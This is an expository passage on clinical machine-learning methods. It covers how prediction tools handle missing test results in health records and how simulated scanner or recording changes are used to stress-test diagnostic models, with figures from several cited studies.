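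## Whether a missing measurement should inform the prediction

A tool can list the tests a patient hasn't had and let the doctor decide what the missing results mean. The model could also use the fact that a test is missing in its prediction. Some developers allow this because doctors order tests for a reason, so the lack of an order is evidence about the patient. Others want predictions that don't depend on ordering habits, because a hospital can change those habits suddenly even when its patients haven't changed.

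Whether a doctor ordered a test can help predict a patient's outcome, even without the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year and checked who was alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, having had the test was associated with whether the patient survived, even after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests, including some ordered at routine check-ups, they were less likely to.

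The researchers also found that a test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of 174 tests. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Doctors rarely test anyone at 4 a.m. unless the patient is very ill, and 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one.

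These comparisons used one test at a time. When a diagnostic tool uses dozens of results, those results already indicate how ill the patient is, so timing would probably add less. The study also predicted death, and a sign of general illness is less useful for telling one disease from another.

### What a doctor learns from a missing test

One reason to use the presence or absence of a test in a prediction is that it carries real information and takes no extra work to collect. A doctor may order a lactate test because a patient looks grey and confused, and neither fact may be in the record. The order is then the only evidence of what the doctor saw, and a model that doesn't use it will be less accurate at that hospital.

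A score that rises because a doctor ordered a test mostly reflects what the doctor already suspected. Worse, a patient whose illness nobody has noticed will have few tests, and a model that treats missing tests as a sign of health would give this patient a low score.

Researchers can partly check whether a model relies on doctors' suspicions by ignoring scores from after doctors became suspicious. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic Sepsis Model this way, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four health systems. The model therefore doesn't depend mainly on those orders, though doctors may show their concern in other ways, such as by ordering blood counts more often.

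### Methods that remove or fill the gaps

Complete-case analysis fits the model only to patients who have every measurement, which can discard most of the data. If a tool uses 20 measurements and each is missing for a random 5% of patients, only 36% of patients have all of them. Patients with complete data also tend to be sicker. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe disease (the fourth class of a standard health scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

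*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that complete-case analysis can still produce a good model if the gaps in the data depend on the measurements but not separately on the diagnosis. However, the resulting model can't give a score to a new patient who lacks a test.

Mean imputation fills each gap with the average from the training data. It assumes that patients without the test resemble the average patient, whatever their other results show. Regression imputation instead estimates the missing value from the patient's other measurements. For instance, the hypothetical Alzheimer's tool could estimate a missing p-tau217 level from the patient's age and brain scan. This works well if the values are missing at random, but badly if doctors skipped the test for reasons that don't appear in the record.

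Multiple imputation makes the same assumption but allows for uncertainty. The program fills each gap several times with different plausible values, fits a model to each completed dataset and averages the models' coefficients. During fitting, it has to use the diagnosis when choosing the values. Otherwise they are related to the disease only through the other measurements, and the model underestimates how much the missing measurement matters. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so a hospital using the tool can't fill the gaps in the same way.

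If a patient has had the same test before, the software can reuse the latest result. This is called last observation carried forward, and it assumes that the value hasn't changed much since. A temperature from an hour ago is usually a good estimate, but a cholesterol level from four years ago may not be. The method can't fill in a value for patients who have never had the test.

A model can sometimes detect which values were missing even after the gaps are filled. If the software replaces every missing value of a measurement with the same average, a flexible model can pick out that number and learn the risk of the patients who have it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate neural network to fill gaps in 39 blood-test measurements, and reports that the prediction model could still partly distinguish measured values from filled ones. Developers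 who want to exclude clinicians' test-ordering habits therefore need to check that they have done so, for example by training a classifier to tell measured values from filled ones.

### Methods that use the gaps as evidence

A missing indicator is an extra input that is 1 if a measurement is missing and 0 if it is present. With one measurement, x, and its indicator, m, a logistic regression becomes

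log-odds of disease = a + b × (1 − m) × x + c × m

For a patient who had the test, the model predicts a + bx, where x is the test result. For a patient who didn't, it predicts a + c, and the developers fit c so that this prediction matches the risk among training patients who lacked the test.

Some tree-based models also use missingness without an explicit indicator. These models repeatedly split patients into groups, for example by whether lactate is above 2. At each such split, the algorithm assigns patients without a lactate result to whichever side gives the smaller error on the training data. If most training patients without the test were well, it will tend to group them with those whose lactate was low. A developer may choose this kind of model to avoid imputation and not realise that it has learned the hospital's test-ordering habits.

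Pattern submodels go further by using a separate model for each combination of available measurements. With two blood tests there are four models: one for patients with both tests, one for each test alone, and one for patients with neither. The number doubles with each extra test, so ten tests need 1,024 models, and many combinations will have too few patients to fit a model. Developers fit each model to patients with the same missing tests, so its predictions also reflect how ill those patients usually are. They can weaken this effect by fitting the model that uses only the first test to everyone who had that test, whether or not they had the second, which also provides more data.

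All three methods assume that a missing test means the same thing in use as in training. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated what happens when it doesn't. The outcome depended on one factor that doctors could measure and another that nobody recorded. Doctors were more likely to take the measurement when both factors were high, and they took it for about half of the 20,000 patients. Groenwold fitted models to these patients and tested them on 20,000 new ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

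| Whom doctors measured among the new patients | Model with an indicator | Model with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.663 |

The AUROC of 0.699 is higher than the 0.663 that a model achieved with no missing data, because the gaps also reflected the unrecorded factor. When doctors measured a random half of patients, the gaps were unrelated to risk, but the model still treated unmeasured patients as healthier, and its AUROC fell to 0.541. When doctors measured everyone, the model ranked patients normally but overestimated their risk by 10 percentage points on average, because it had learned the effect of the measurement from patients whom doctors chose to measure, who were sicker than the rest.

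The simulation makes multiple imputation look too good. The model had only one input, so when that was missing, the imputation could estimate it only from the outcome, which a hospital wouldn't yet know when making a prediction. Without the outcome, the best possible AUROC with a random half of the values missing is about 0.60. This is still higher than 0.541, so the warning about indicators holds, but the difference is only half as large as the table suggests.

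Using the tool could change how doctors order tests. Groenwold imagines a family doctor who learns that a missing cholesterol test lowers a patient's predicted risk of heart disease and then starts ordering the test for different people. Habits are more likely to stay the same if the model runs in the background and staff don't know which inputs it uses. But doctors who don't know the inputs would find it harder to spot a prediction that rests on missing results.

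### When a blank has two meanings

Many records don't show whether a value is missing. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* points out that hospitals record the diseases they find but rarely those they looked for and ruled out. A blank can therefore mean either that the patient doesn't have the condition or that nobody checked for it.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider in the United States that tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19 and had only 40.5% of them recorded as vaccinated. According to public health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. The provider's records probably missed many people who were vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump although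 nobody's health had changed.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding, such as a family history of the disease. The risk of disease is 50% for patients with the finding and 5% for those without it. One hospital asks a random 90% of its patients about the finding, and another asks a random 50%. Both record the answer only if it is yes.

Of every 1,000 patients at the first hospital, 180 have the finding on record. The other 820 have a blank, including 20 who have the finding but weren't asked. Of these 820, 800 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.50 = 50 have the disease, so their risk is 50/820, or 6.1%. At the second hospital, 900 patients have a blank, including 100 with the finding. Their risk is (40 + 50)/900, or 10%.

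A model from the first hospital would therefore predict about 55 cases among the second hospital's 900 blanks, when there are 90. Both hospitals could avoid the error by also recording when the answer is no:

| Entry in the record | Risk if staff ask 90% | Risk if staff ask 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Blank, when staff record only yes | 6.1% | 10% |
| No | 5% | 5% |
| Not asked | 14% | 14% |

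With the extra entries, each entry means the same at both hospitals, and only the number of patients with each entry differs. The 14% is the average risk of all patients, because staff chose at random whom to ask.

### Why indicators sometimes make a model more stable

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define missingness shift as a change in the process that causes values to be missing, while the joint distribution of the true measurements and the outcome stays the same. They show that if the record indicates which values are missing, missingness shift can reduce to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the risk for any given input doesn't.

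The proof is short. Let c be the measurements that every patient has, and assume that the pattern of gaps, m, depends only on c. Then

p(y, x_obs, m, c) = p(m | c) × p(y, x_obs, c)

where x_obs stands for the other recorded values and y for the diagnosis. To get the risk of disease, divide this by its sum over all possible diagnoses. The factor p(m | c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving p(y | x_obs, c). The hospital's ordering habits affect only the factor that cancelled, so the correct prediction is the same everywhere. As with a pure population shift, a sufficiently flexible model needs no correction if its training data included the patterns of gaps it will meet. A simpler one may need developers to reweight the training patients so that their mix of inputs matches the new hospital's.

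This result weakens the case against indicators, because they can protect a model against changes in recording, as the extra entries did in the example. But the guarantee holds only when the pattern of gaps drops out of the formula, that is, when a gap adds nothing to what the rest of the record shows. When doctors order tests because of a suspicion they don't write down, p(m | c) doesn't fully describe the gaps and no longer cancels. For example, staff at the first hospital might skip the question only for patients who look well, whose risk might be 2%, while staff at the second skip it when the clinic is busy, so that the risk is 14%. A model that learned the indicator at the first hospital would then greatly underestimate the risk for these patients at the second.

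So the guarantee fails in exactly the cases where supporters of indicators expect the largest gain in accuracy. Better records could reduce the conflict. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* notes that when sicker patients have more tests, results are missing at random only if the record shows how sick each patient is. If a hospital recorded why doctors ordered each test, the model could use some of their otherwise hidden suspicions as ordinary inputs.

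### How badly a model can fail without indicators

Zhou and colleagues also examined models that receive a zero for every missing value, with nothing to distinguish it from a real zero. Suppose tests A and B measure the same thing. The first hospital almost always records test B and rarely test A, and the second does the opposite. A linear model fitted at the first hospital gives nearly all the weight to test B, so at the second hospital it does no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

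It can also do much worse than that. Let x₁ and three noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the simplest version of the paper's second example,

x₂ = −3x₁ + noise, and y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

The two effects of x₁ cancel, so y has a variance of 2. A linear model predicts y well when it has both inputs. If the new hospital never records x₁, the software enters 0 and the model's prediction is just x₂. That prediction is off by 3x₁ plus noise, so the average squared error is 10, five times the error from always guessing the average of y. Zhou and colleagues show that larger cancelling effects can make the error any multiple of that baseline.

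Developers generally can't tell from the data how many values are missing. If a finding is recorded for 25% of patients, it might be present in 25% and always recorded, or present in 50% and recorded half the time. But if the finding is equally common at both hospitals, developers can calculate how much less often the new hospital records it. In the family history example, the first hospital has it on record for 18% of patients and the second for 10%, so the ratio, k, is 10/18, or 0.56.

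Developers can use this ratio to adapt the model without any diagnoses from the new hospital. They can delete a random 44% of the recorded findings from the first hospital's data, so the share falls from 18% to 10%, and then refit the model. A blank in the altered data has a risk of 10%, as at the new hospital. The method works only when the new hospital records less, because developers can't restore findings that nobody wrote down.

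For linear models there is also a formula that works in both directions:

β_new = M⁻¹ (k ⊙ v)

Here M contains the average products of the inputs with each other at the new hospital, and v contains the average product of each input with the outcome at the old one. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of v is multiplied by the ratio for that input. (The published formula has 1 − k in place of k, but the paper's own derivation gives k.)

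In the example the inputs are a constant 1, for which k is 1, and the recorded finding. At the old hospital, the average of the outcome is 0.14 and its average product with the finding is 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09. Multiplying 0.09 by 10/18 gives 0.05. The new coefficients then solve two equations:

β₀ + 0.1β₁ = 0.14

0.1β₀ + 0.1β₁ = 0.05

The solution is β₀ = 0.10 and β₁ = 0.40, so the model now correctly predicts a risk of 10% for a blank and 50% for a recorded finding.

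In a simulation with two identical tests, the formula reduced a linear model's squared error from 1.26 to 0.19. Guessing the average gives an error of about 1, and the best possible linear model had an error of 0.18. Boosted trees had an error of 0.17 without any correction, because they can use whichever test is present.

The method did worse on real data. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care at one hospital and tested them at another, in both directions. The uncorrected models had AUROCs of 0.593 and 0.576, which fell to 0.540 and 0.556 with the formula and to 0.555 and 0.511 with random deletion. The two hospitals probably had different patients, and doctors probably chose tests according to each patient's condition, so the method's assumptions didn't hold. For example, if one hospital has fewer patients with a finding, the method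 wrongly treats the difference as poor recording. Zhou and colleagues suggest using it around a sudden change in paperwork at a single hospital, where the patients before and after should be similar.

### Training with inputs removed at random

Developers can use random deletion even if they don't know which tests a future hospital will skip. In each training step, the program removes whole inputs at random, such as the blood panel or the scan, but keeps the correct diagnosis. The network has to predict that diagnosis from the remaining inputs. Because the removals are random, the network can't learn that a removed input is a sign of health.

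Zhou and colleagues show how random removal affects a linear model. If a program deletes input j with probability m_j and scales up the remaining values to compensate, the effect is the same as adding a penalty proportional to

(m_j / (1 − m_j)) × β_j²

for each input's coefficient, β_j. The factor m_j / (1 − m_j) is 0.11 if the program removes the input 10% of the time, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. The penalty discourages the model from relying heavily on an input that is often absent, so it spreads the weight over other inputs that contain the same information.

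However, a linear model can't adapt fully to each combination of missing measurements. Suppose two tests both give the value z, which is also the best prediction, and the program independently replaces each test with 0 half the time. The best linear model gives each test a weight of 2/3. It predicts 4z/3 when both tests are present and 2z/3 when only one is, so it is off by a third of z in both cases. A network that also receives indicators of which tests are missing can learn to predict z in both cases.

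This method suits hospitals that skip tests because a machine is broken or a laboratory is closed. If doctors skip a test because the patient is obviously well, the network will overestimate the risk, since it has learned to ignore the fact that a test was skipped. The network may also still learn something from real gaps in the training data, which are mixed with the artificial ones. Developers who want to prevent this should start with patients whose records are as complete as possible.

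### Matching the method to the way hospitals will use the tool

Even a sensible method of handling missing measurements can give misleading results if developers test the model with one method and hospitals use it with another. Tsvetanova and colleagues tested combinations of methods in 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 simulated patients for development and another 100,000 for validation. The data included two measurements per patient, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The reasons it was missing could differ between the development and validation groups.

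The right way to handle missing measurements depends on whether doctors can use the tool on patients with missing tests. If the tool will require every measurement, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend developing and validating it on complete data or with multiple imputation that uses the diagnosis. If it will accept gaps, they recommend handling them the same way in development, validation and use. They prefer regression imputation or pattern submodels here, because a hospital can apply either to a new patient without the original data.

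QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke, handles missing data differently in use than it did in development. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers used multiple imputation, as if every future patient would have complete data, but the calculator substitutes average values when a doctor leaves something out. Validating such a tool with multiple imputation shows how well it would work if nothing were missing, but not how well it works when an average stands in for a patient's cholesterol. The researchers think developers should ideally build separate models for complete and incomplete data.

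This result is partly true by definition. The researchers defined a model's performance in use as its performance on the validation data with the hospital's method for filling gaps, so validating with that method had to give the right answer. The size of the errors from other combinations is more informative, as is the finding that these errors depended mainly on the method used in validation, not the one used in development. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore fill gaps the way it plans to in practice, even if the developers used a different method.

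The researchers also analysed 6,600 lung operations, after which 204 patients died within 90 days. A measure of how well the lungs absorb gas was missing for 1,208 patients. Regression imputation and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of performance, so it mattered little here if validation used one and deployment used the other. For a model that would run with regression imputation, validating on complete cases or filling gaps with average values gave quite different estimates.

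Matching the methods doesn't protect a tool from later changes in how clinicians order tests. In simulations where a value's absence depended on both the value and the outcome, all the methods gave biased estimates of how a tool would perform on complete data.

### Patients whom staff measure every few hours

The best method also depends on how often staff take measurements. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using data from a children's intensive care unit in San Francisco, covering 886 children and 1,220 periods on a breathing tube. The main task was to predict 12 hours ahead whether staff would successfully remove the tube.

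The researchers divided each child's stay into four-hour windows. About 18% of the values were missing, ranging from none for age to 77% for the white blood cell count. They filled these gaps to create a complete dataset, then deleted values from it so they could fill the new gaps and compare each result with the value they had deleted. They deleted values in 15 ways, which differed in why values were missing and how many were, and made 20 datasets each way, or 300 in all.

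Carrying the last value forward gave the most accurate estimates of missing values, followed by random forest imputation, which predicts each value with many decision trees. Carrying values forward was also generally best for predicting the outcomes, but it improved on other methods by an average of only 1.28%. When boosted trees made the predictions, filling gaps with the mean or leaving them empty worked almost as well, as measured by the average of sensitivity and specificity. On AUROC, random forest imputation was slightly better than carrying values forward until the researchers doubled the original share of missing data. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing.

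The study's design gave an advantage to carrying values forward, because the researchers had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring measurements. The method still came first when they looked only at values that staff had measured. It worked best for measurements that change slowly. In intensive care, nurses and doctors usually repeat a measurement if they expect an important change, so an old value is often still right. The same method would be much riskier for a patient who visits a clinic once a year.

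Digitale and colleagues left out missing indicators because test-ordering habits might change. But they created gaps the same way in the training and test data, so the study can't show which method best withstands such a change. They warn that tree models may learn from the gaps and advise hospitals to monitor the pattern of missing data. Carrying values forward can have a similar problem if developers give the model the age of each value. The age helps the model discount old results, but the Boston study found that the time between tests is a strong sign of how worried doctors are.

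### A sepsis score that waits for a blood count

A tool can also give no prediction until an important result arrives. For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic recommends discarding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because these early scores varied too much in the company's own tests. Wong and colleagues followed this rule, so they excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then.

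The rule excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. None of these patients could have set off an alert before sepsis began, so the model's sensitivity among all sepsis cases was lower than the 60% that the researchers had fixed for the evaluation:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity among the remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
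| Sensitivity among all cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

At Michigan, the evaluation included 1,345 patients with sepsis and left out about 580 others. The harm may be smaller than it looks, because some patients who have sepsis within an hour of arrival are so ill that doctors will recognise it without a tool. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals to how quickly staff can draw blood and get a result, which depends on their routines, the number of patients and access to a laboratory. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could therefore get very different coverage from it.

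The exclusion also affects the comparison with version 1, which doesn't need a blood count in the first hour. To keep the groups the same, the researchers removed these patients from the results for both versions. The comparison therefore leaves out any early case that version 1 flagged while version 2 had no usable score.

Withholding a score is safer than filling in a blood count that nobody measured, as long as staff can tell that the score is missing. If the screen shows a zero or an empty box, nurses may read it as low risk when the patient's blood test is delayed.

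## Whether simulated acquisition changes predict real failures

Scanning the same people on two machines is the clearest way to measure how a new machine affects a tool's accuracy, but no hospital can scan its patients under every protocol. Even a few dozen scans of one person would take hours, and repeated X-rays or tracer injections would add radiation. Developers can instead run a stress test, in which they take real data, calculate how it would have looked under other conditions, and measure how the tool's performance changes.

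Simulating an acquisition change leaves the patients and their diagnoses the same, so a fall in accuracy can't come from a different mix of patients or a different definition of the disease. It could still come from a flaw in the simulation. Few researchers have checked whether tools respond to a simulated change as they do to the real one.

### Forty-nine versions of the same scan

*Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) is the final version of the paper from which the invented hospital's scanner took its echo times. The researchers simulated FLAIR scans of people with multiple sclerosis and tested two networks that outline MS lesions. They used the standard equation for the brightness of a tissue in a FLAIR scan:

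s = ρ × (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

The tissue determines ρ (roughly its water content), T1 and T2. The scanner's settings are the echo time (TE), the inversion time (TI), the repetition time (TR) and the time of the last echo in each cycle (TE_last).

The method has five steps:

1. A program outlines the grey matter, white matter and fluid in a real scan. The lesion outlines come from experts.
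2. The program estimates how much of each tissue every point contains. A point at the edge of a lesion might be 60% white matter and 40% lesion.
3. It searches for T1 and T2 values with which the equation reproduces the contrast between tissues in the real scan.
4. It subtracts the calculated image from the real one. The remainder, called the texture map, contains noise, artefacts and everything else that the equation leaves out.
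5. It puts new echo and inversion times into the equation, mixes the tissues in the same proportions and adds the texture map back.

If white matter has a T2 of 70 milliseconds and a lesion has a T2 of 150, the echo-time part of the equation, e^(−TE/T2), makes the lesion 1.9 times as bright as white matter at an echo time of 84 milliseconds and 3.1 times as bright at 150. If T1 is 1,000 milliseconds for white matter and 1,500 for the lesion, and TR is 9,000, the part in brackets multiplies this brightness ratio by 0.70 at an inversion time of 2,200 milliseconds and by 0.80 at 2,900. With equal water content, the lesion is 1.3 times as bright as white matter when the echo and inversion times are both short and 2.5 times as bright when both are long.

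The researchers started with 20 real scans and simulated each one at seven echo times and seven inversion times, making 49 versions. They ran both networks on every version and calculated the average F1 score for finding lesions. To each network's 49 averages they fitted a quadratic surface:

F1 = c₀ + c₁TE + c₂TI + c₃TE² + c₄TI² + c₅(TE × TI)

The published equation also has a term in (TE × TI)², but the paper gives no coefficient for it. The surface fitted both networks well, with an R² of 0.982 for nnU-Net and 0.991 for SegResNet, where 1 is a perfect fit. The scores in this table are calculated from the published coefficients.

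| Echo time | Inversion time | nnU-Net | SegResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ms (original scan) | 2,800 ms (original scan) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 150 ms | 2,900 ms | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 150 ms | 2,200 ms | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 84 ms | 2,900 ms | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 84 ms | 2,200 ms | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At the original settings, the networks' measured scores were 0.61 and 0.44, close to the surface. Both networks found almost no lesions when both times were short. Posselt and colleagues suggest this happened because lesions stood out less in these simulated images than in the training images.

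They also conclude that echo time has more influence than inversion time, because its coefficients are larger. But those coefficients give the effect of one millisecond, and the inversion time varied over 700 milliseconds while the echo time varied over only 66. Lengthening the echo time over its full range raises nnU-Net's score by about 0.34 on average, compared with about 0.32 for the inversion time. For SegResNet the figures are 0.25 and 0.21. Echo time still has the larger effect, but a hospital that standardised only the echo time would leave almost half of the combined effect in place.

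### The check against ten volunteers

To test whether the simulated images were realistic, the researchers scanned ten healthy volunteers with one protocol from the middle of the range and one from each of its four corners. They simulated the corner scans from the middle one and compared each tissue's brightness in the simulated and real scans. The average difference was 12% to 19% in white matter, 7% to 9% in grey matter and 22% to 75% in the fluid around the brain.

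The percentage errors for fluid exaggerate the problem because FLAIR is designed to make fluid almost black, so even a small error is a large percentage of the signal. The white matter error probably comes mostly from the T2 estimate, which averaged 69 milliseconds, compared with 94 when measured directly. When the echo time increases from 112 to 150 milliseconds, tissue with a T2 of 69 milliseconds keeps 58% of its brightness, while tissue with a T2 of 94 milliseconds keeps 67%. The simulated tissue is therefore about 14% too dark, which accounts for most of the 18% to 19% error at the longer echo time. Posselt and colleagues point out that published T2 values vary by similar amounts.

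The volunteers had no lesions, so this check tests only the images, not the networks' scores. Nobody scanned MS patients at the different settings to see whether the F1 score really falls to 0.03. The networks scored almost the same on the real scans and on simulated versions with the original settings, but they were bound to, because the texture map puts back whatever the equation missed.

The F1 scores come from only twenty scans, too few for them to apply to patients in general. The program needs the original scan's settings, which only one of the public MS datasets provided in full. It also keeps the texture map fixed, although a different protocol could change the noise or the artefacts. Many three-dimensional sequences use techniques that affect contrast but are missing from the scan's stored settings. The researchers consider the method good enough to compare the influence of different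 settings and roughly identify safe ones, but not to predict exact scores.

### Deleting measurements and inventing patients

Hospital records have no physical equation like FLAIR's, so researchers often use a simpler method: they delete values from fairly complete records and measure how much accuracy falls. *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care* uses three patterns seen in real intensive care data. In the first, single values disappear at random. In the second, all four measurements stop for one to three hours, as they might when staff take a patient for a scan. In the third, one measurement stops for four hours, as it might when a sensor slips off. Together they remove about 30% of the data.

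The pattern of missing values matters because random gaps are easy to fill. If a program deletes a random 10% of hourly values, the value from the hour before is still available 90% of the time. But in the third hour of an interruption, the latest value is three hours old and no other measurements from that hour are available. A tool tested only with random gaps can therefore seem more dependable than it is.

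Researchers can also remove a whole source of data. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes models that predict death within 30 days from data collected in the first six hours of intensive care. Adding radiology reports and electrocardiogram (ECG) results did not measurably improve the predictions, so a hospital without them might lose little accuracy. The researchers entered zeros for patients who had no ECG, so the ECG inputs also indicated whether anyone had ordered one, and removing them removes that information too. The researchers left out discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay and which can reveal how it ended. Including them would probably have made text seem indispensable.

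In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) simulated very sick patients instead of deleting data. They took the records of real intensive care patients who had survived with healthy readings and changed one or more readings to dangerous values for the whole 48 hours. This produced 177,507 test cases for models that predict death in hospital. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries.

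One neural network gave patients with dangerously fast breathing an average risk of 0.05, below the alarm threshold of 0.22. It gave a risk of 0.01 to an invented patient who showed no movement response and 0.58 to an otherwise identical one who could move a little. A logistic regression did better on brain injuries, giving every severe case a risk of at least 0.3. But when only one vital sign was abnormal, it recognised just 38% of the cases, the same share as one of the neural networks.

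The 66% is not an error rate for real patients. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges. They counted every patient with a persistently dangerous reading as a death, but a real patient with high blood sugar and otherwise normal readings will often survive. Most of the cases came from altering the records of five people, and some had combinations that are rare in practice, such as a body temperature below 34°C with otherwise healthy readings. The stronger evidence is that the networks sometimes gave the sicker of two patients the lower risk, which is a fault whether or not either would have died.

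### A simulated emergency department

*Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard, 2026) simulated changes to a hospital while keeping its patients the same. It used an agent-based model, in which individual patients follow set rules and compete for shared resources. Patients arrive at an emergency department, where the sickest get beds first and everyone waits for the same clinicians and imaging equipment. The simulated patients have the recorded characteristics of real patients from a Boston hospital. The tested tools predicted whether a patient would stay longer than four hours. This is a planning problem rather than a diagnostic one, but crowding could also affect diagnostic tools if staff start to skip or delay tests.

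Under ordinary conditions, the simulation matched the real data well. The median stay was 5.81 hours in the simulation and 5.85 in the real data, and the tools were about as accurate on simulated patients as on real ones. In a simulated four-day disaster, with up to 20% more arrivals, up to 20% fewer clinicians or laboratory delays of up to 20 minutes, sensitivity fell by 0.01 to 0.04.

With 20% more arrivals, one tool's sensitivity fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, but the number of stays over four hours that it missed rose from 6.6 to 11.2 per 100 patients. About a quarter of that increase would have happened even at the old sensitivity, because more patients stayed that long. PPV rose for the same reason, from 0.80 to 0.88, so a hospital watching only PPV would have thought the tool was improving.

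These tools use only facts about the patient, such as age and vital signs. The simulation left those unchanged, so each patient got the same prediction as before. This result supports giving such tools an input for how busy the department is. It is weaker evidence about real disasters, because patients would have different injuries after an earthquake, and arrivals might rise by far more than 20%. Delos Reyes and colleagues had no data from a real disaster to compare with.

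### Blurring, editing and virtual patients

The easiest stress test for images is a corruption suite, a set of standard changes, such as blur, noise, and altered brightness or contrast, that anyone can apply to any image in seconds. But developers commonly augment their training data with the same changes, and a network trained that way will probably do well on the test. These changes also can't imitate the effect of a different MRI echo time.

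Generative models can make more specific changes. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on chest X-rays with text descriptions, so that it could add or remove signs of disease on request. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time.

In one test, the X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from one hospital and those of people without it from another. The researchers removed the signs of disease but left everything that identified the hospital, such as the markers in the corner. A classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital still reported COVID-19. In another test, they removed a pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) from the images but left the tube used to treat it. A classifier that had learned to detect the tube still reported a pneumothorax.

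Such tests work only if the editing tool changes nothing but the intended feature. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes usually appear together in the training images, so a generative model that removes one tends to remove the other. RadEdit prevents this with two masks. It follows the text prompt inside the "edit" mask and restores the original image inside the "keep" mask after every step. Everywhere else, it may make small adjustments so that the edit blends in. An older tool, DiffEdit, had only an edit mask and could leave visible seams at the mask's border. Another, LANCE, had no masks and sometimes moved the edge of the lung.

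A virtual imaging trial simulates both the patient and the scanner. *ISIT-GEN* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used one to test CTLESS, software for heart scans that use a radioactive tracer. The body absorbs some of the radiation before it reaches the detector, and CTLESS corrects for this without the usual extra CT scan. A comparison in real patients would have meant injecting each one several times, and nobody would have known for certain which hearts had poor blood flow.

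The team built 266 virtual patients from real CT scans and gave 131 of them artificial defects in blood flow, each in 27 versions. It then simulated the paths of individual particles of radiation through each body and into scanners from GE, Philips and Siemens. CTLESS was trained only on GE data, but its AUROC for detecting the defects was close to that of the standard CT-based method on all three scanners.

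The trial could miss some problems. The tracer stayed still in the virtual patients, unlike in real ones. A computer program read the scans, and it was given the location in the heart to examine. All the virtual bodies came from CT scans made with one type of machine. The researchers present the trial as a way to choose which methods deserve a real clinical test, which seems the right use for it.

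### Simulated and real drops side by side

The most direct evidence on whether simulations predict real failures comes from Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained one generative model on chest X-rays and another on mammograms, with each image labelled by the scanner that made it. To simulate a new scanner, the model encodes an image as a set of numbers, changes the scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The resulting counterfactual image estimates how the same patient would have looked on the other scanner.

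The team then trained classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on counterfactual images simulating a second scanner, real images from that second scanner, and images with simple corruptions. The X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia and the mammography classifiers graded breast density. For the chest X-ray scanners, the change in performance on counterfactual images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple corruptions. For mammography, the correlation for counterfactual images was 0.69.

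A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted drop is the right size. The table gives the average difference between the simulated and real changes in performance, measured by average precision for the X-rays and AUROC for the mammograms.

| Real images from | Counterfactual images | Simple corruptions, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Philips (chest X-ray) | 0.017 | 0.041 to 0.045 |
| IDC (chest X-ray) | 0.032 | 0.031 to 0.086 |
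| Senograph 2000D (mammography) | 0.031 | 0.033 to 0.040 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammography) | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Clearview CSm (mammography) | 0.003 | 0.013 to 0.019 |

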